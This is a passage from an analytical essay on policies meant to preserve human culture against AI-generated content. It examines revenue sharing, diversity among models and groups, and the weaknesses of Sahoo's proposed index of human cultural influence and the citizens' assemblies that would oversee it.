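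A more modest aim is to preserve skills. Paying a few dozen novelists might hardly affect the human share of what people read, but it would make returning to human novels later much easier. The cost does not rise as machine output grows.

Many proposals would take the money from AI companies. Sahoo would require AI systems in creative fields to keep human production economically viable through compulsory sharing of licensing revenue. Wendel cites an industry study involving Deezer, which forecasts that nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. The organisations behind these forecasts have a stake in the answer, but the figures give some idea of the sums involved.

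Replacing lost income does not necessarily raise h. Licence fees go to whoever owns the works that AI systems use, including heirs and companies that own old catalogues and may never commission another song. In Luo and colleagues' model, paying for training data even let the weaker creator stay in business without selling anything. Payments for new work would raise h more directly, but they would tempt applicants to submit machine-made work as their own. Funding live performance avoids part of that problem because the audience can see who is singing, but they still can't tell whether a person wrote the song.

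### Keeping groups and models different

The measures discussed so far change the relative shares of human and machine-generated content. Zhong and colleagues are more concerned with the variation that cumulative culture needs. They recommend preserving boundaries between organisations, training specialised models instead of a single general model, and making training data more varied. Their simulations reliably favoured using AI as a complement only when the boundaries between organisations were very strong.

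Under Henrich's formula, splitting a population into g equal groups that never learn skills from one another reduces skill growth by β ln g per generation. For 1,000 people without AI, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, three closed groups would improve by 2.19 a generation instead of 2.74, because each group misses the best ideas of the other two.

Closing the groups could still be worthwhile. With the parameter values Zhong and colleagues used when varying boundary strength, an open population of 1,000 people who use AI as a substitute improves by only 0.24 a generation. If closing the groups led everyone to use AI as a complement, each group with more than about 35 members would improve faster than that. With the values printed for their single-group run, which may contain an error, the minimum is about 290 members. Boundaries could therefore help between large organisations, but probably not between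 small choirs.

Closed groups have other weaknesses. In Digico, propaganda worked best when each agent ignored half of the channels, so a group that hears from few outsiders may be easier for a machine to capture. Small groups can also lose a good idea by chance, and without outside contact they have no one to relearn it from.

Boundaries between groups also fail if the groups all use the same AI system. Ten choirs that never meet but ask one chatbot for help may drift towards the same few tunes. Variety among models therefore seems the better part of the recommendation, because it could preserve differences while still letting people learn freely from one another. This variety is harder to achieve than the number of AI companies suggests, because developers train many models on overlapping text. A specialised model may also be less useful to a singer with wide interests.

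### Sahoo's plan for governing culture

Sahoo proposes putting many such decisions under public control. An index would measure human influence over culture, citizens' assemblies would set the limits, and regulators would enforce them. An international body would coordinate between countries, because AI content crosses borders easily and companies could otherwise move to countries with the weakest rules.

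The index is a weighted average of four scores, each between 0 and 1.

| Score | How it is calculated | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 minus AI's share of attention, weighted across kinds of culture | Classifying AI-assisted work |
| Selection | Share of curation decisions with meaningful human oversight, weighted by audience | Defining meaningful oversight |
| Participation | Social time with people divided by social time with people and AI | Surveys and device logs that intrude on privacy |
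| Diversity | Entropy of AI output divided by entropy of human output, capped at 1 | A human baseline that can shrink |

The production score is the easiest to estimate. On Deezer it would be between 0.97 and 0.99, even though AI tracks make up about half of uploads on some days.

The selection score is easier to manipulate because oversight counts as meaningful only if a person can override the algorithm and does so at more than a minimum rate. A platform could meet that rate by having staff make pointless changes. The rule would also fail a platform whose editors rarely disagreed with a good algorithm.

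Entropy measures how evenly output is spread across categories such as languages and artistic traditions. If people divide their work equally among eight styles and an AI system divides its work equally among four, their entropies are 3 and 2 bits, and the diversity score is 2/3, or 0.67. If people then abandon four of their styles, the score rises to 1, even though the culture has become narrower. Sahoo recognises this problem and proposes that the assemblies recalibrate the minimum.

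Combining the four scores can hide the differences that matter most. In the first of the two towns compared earlier, people sing machine-made tunes. If they choose the tunes themselves, the town scores 0 for production and 1 for selection. In the second town, a company's software picks human-made tunes, so the scores are reversed. If both towns score 1 on the other two measures and all four have equal weight, each gets 0.75, although people in the second may have less control over their culture. Publishing the four scores separately would be more useful.

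Sahoo would also order a review whenever any score fell by more than a set amount within 12 months. If that amount were five points, a score could fall by four points a year for a decade without triggering a review. A measure meant to catch gradual disempowerment also needs absolute warning levels.

#### Who would decide

Assemblies chosen by lot would set the weights and limits, with guaranteed places for Indigenous peoples, linguistic minorities and other marginalised communities. Their decisions would bind regulators, subject to judicial review of fundamental rights. Ordinary citizens with time and expert advice may well judge these questions better than AI companies or officials.

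Before the first draw, someone must still decide which communities exist and how many places each deserves. Sahoo says that places should reflect a community's cultural stake rather than its electoral weight, but gives no way to measure that stake. Sahoo also acknowledges that asking what a community values can fix in place an identity its members dispute, and that organised interests could capture an assembly.

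If cultural capture conceals itself, as claimed, AI can also shape the values of assembly members without their noticing. The proposed answer is for assemblies to consider each new class of AI cultural application before its release. That helps with new products, but the members will already have spent years with older ones.

#### The threat to free expression

The plan's most troubling requirement for free expression is that a company would have to demonstrate the "cultural safety" of any new class of application to get approval before release. Sahoo proves that an application can cause no cultural disempowerment while it waits for approval. The same would be true of a ban, and the proof leaves out what people might have written or learned with the application in the meantime.

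The plan's best defence is that it would license classes of systems, not individual songs or opinions. Requiring an AI companion to disclose that it is artificial, or forbidding it from exploiting loneliness to keep people talking, restricts a product's behaviour more than anyone's speech.

The minimum for diversity is harder to defend in this way. It measures, among other things, the range of values in a system's output, so a regulator would have to classify what the system writes by the values it expresses. A system that wrote songs only in Gaelic, in one tradition and for one church, could have an entropy close to zero and would then fail the test because it served a small community. The rule would also discourage the specialised models that Zhong and colleagues recommend, which may each be narrow but differ greatly from one another. Applying the minimum to all systems together would remove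 this problem, but no single company would then be responsible for meeting it.

Assemblies could achieve much of this with narrower powers. They could require large platforms to publish the production and selection scores, give users a real choice of recommendation rules, and set conditions for products such as companions that create emotional dependence. They would not need to approve every new writing or music tool. But some harmful products would reach the public before anyone could act, which Sahoo wants prior approval to prevent.
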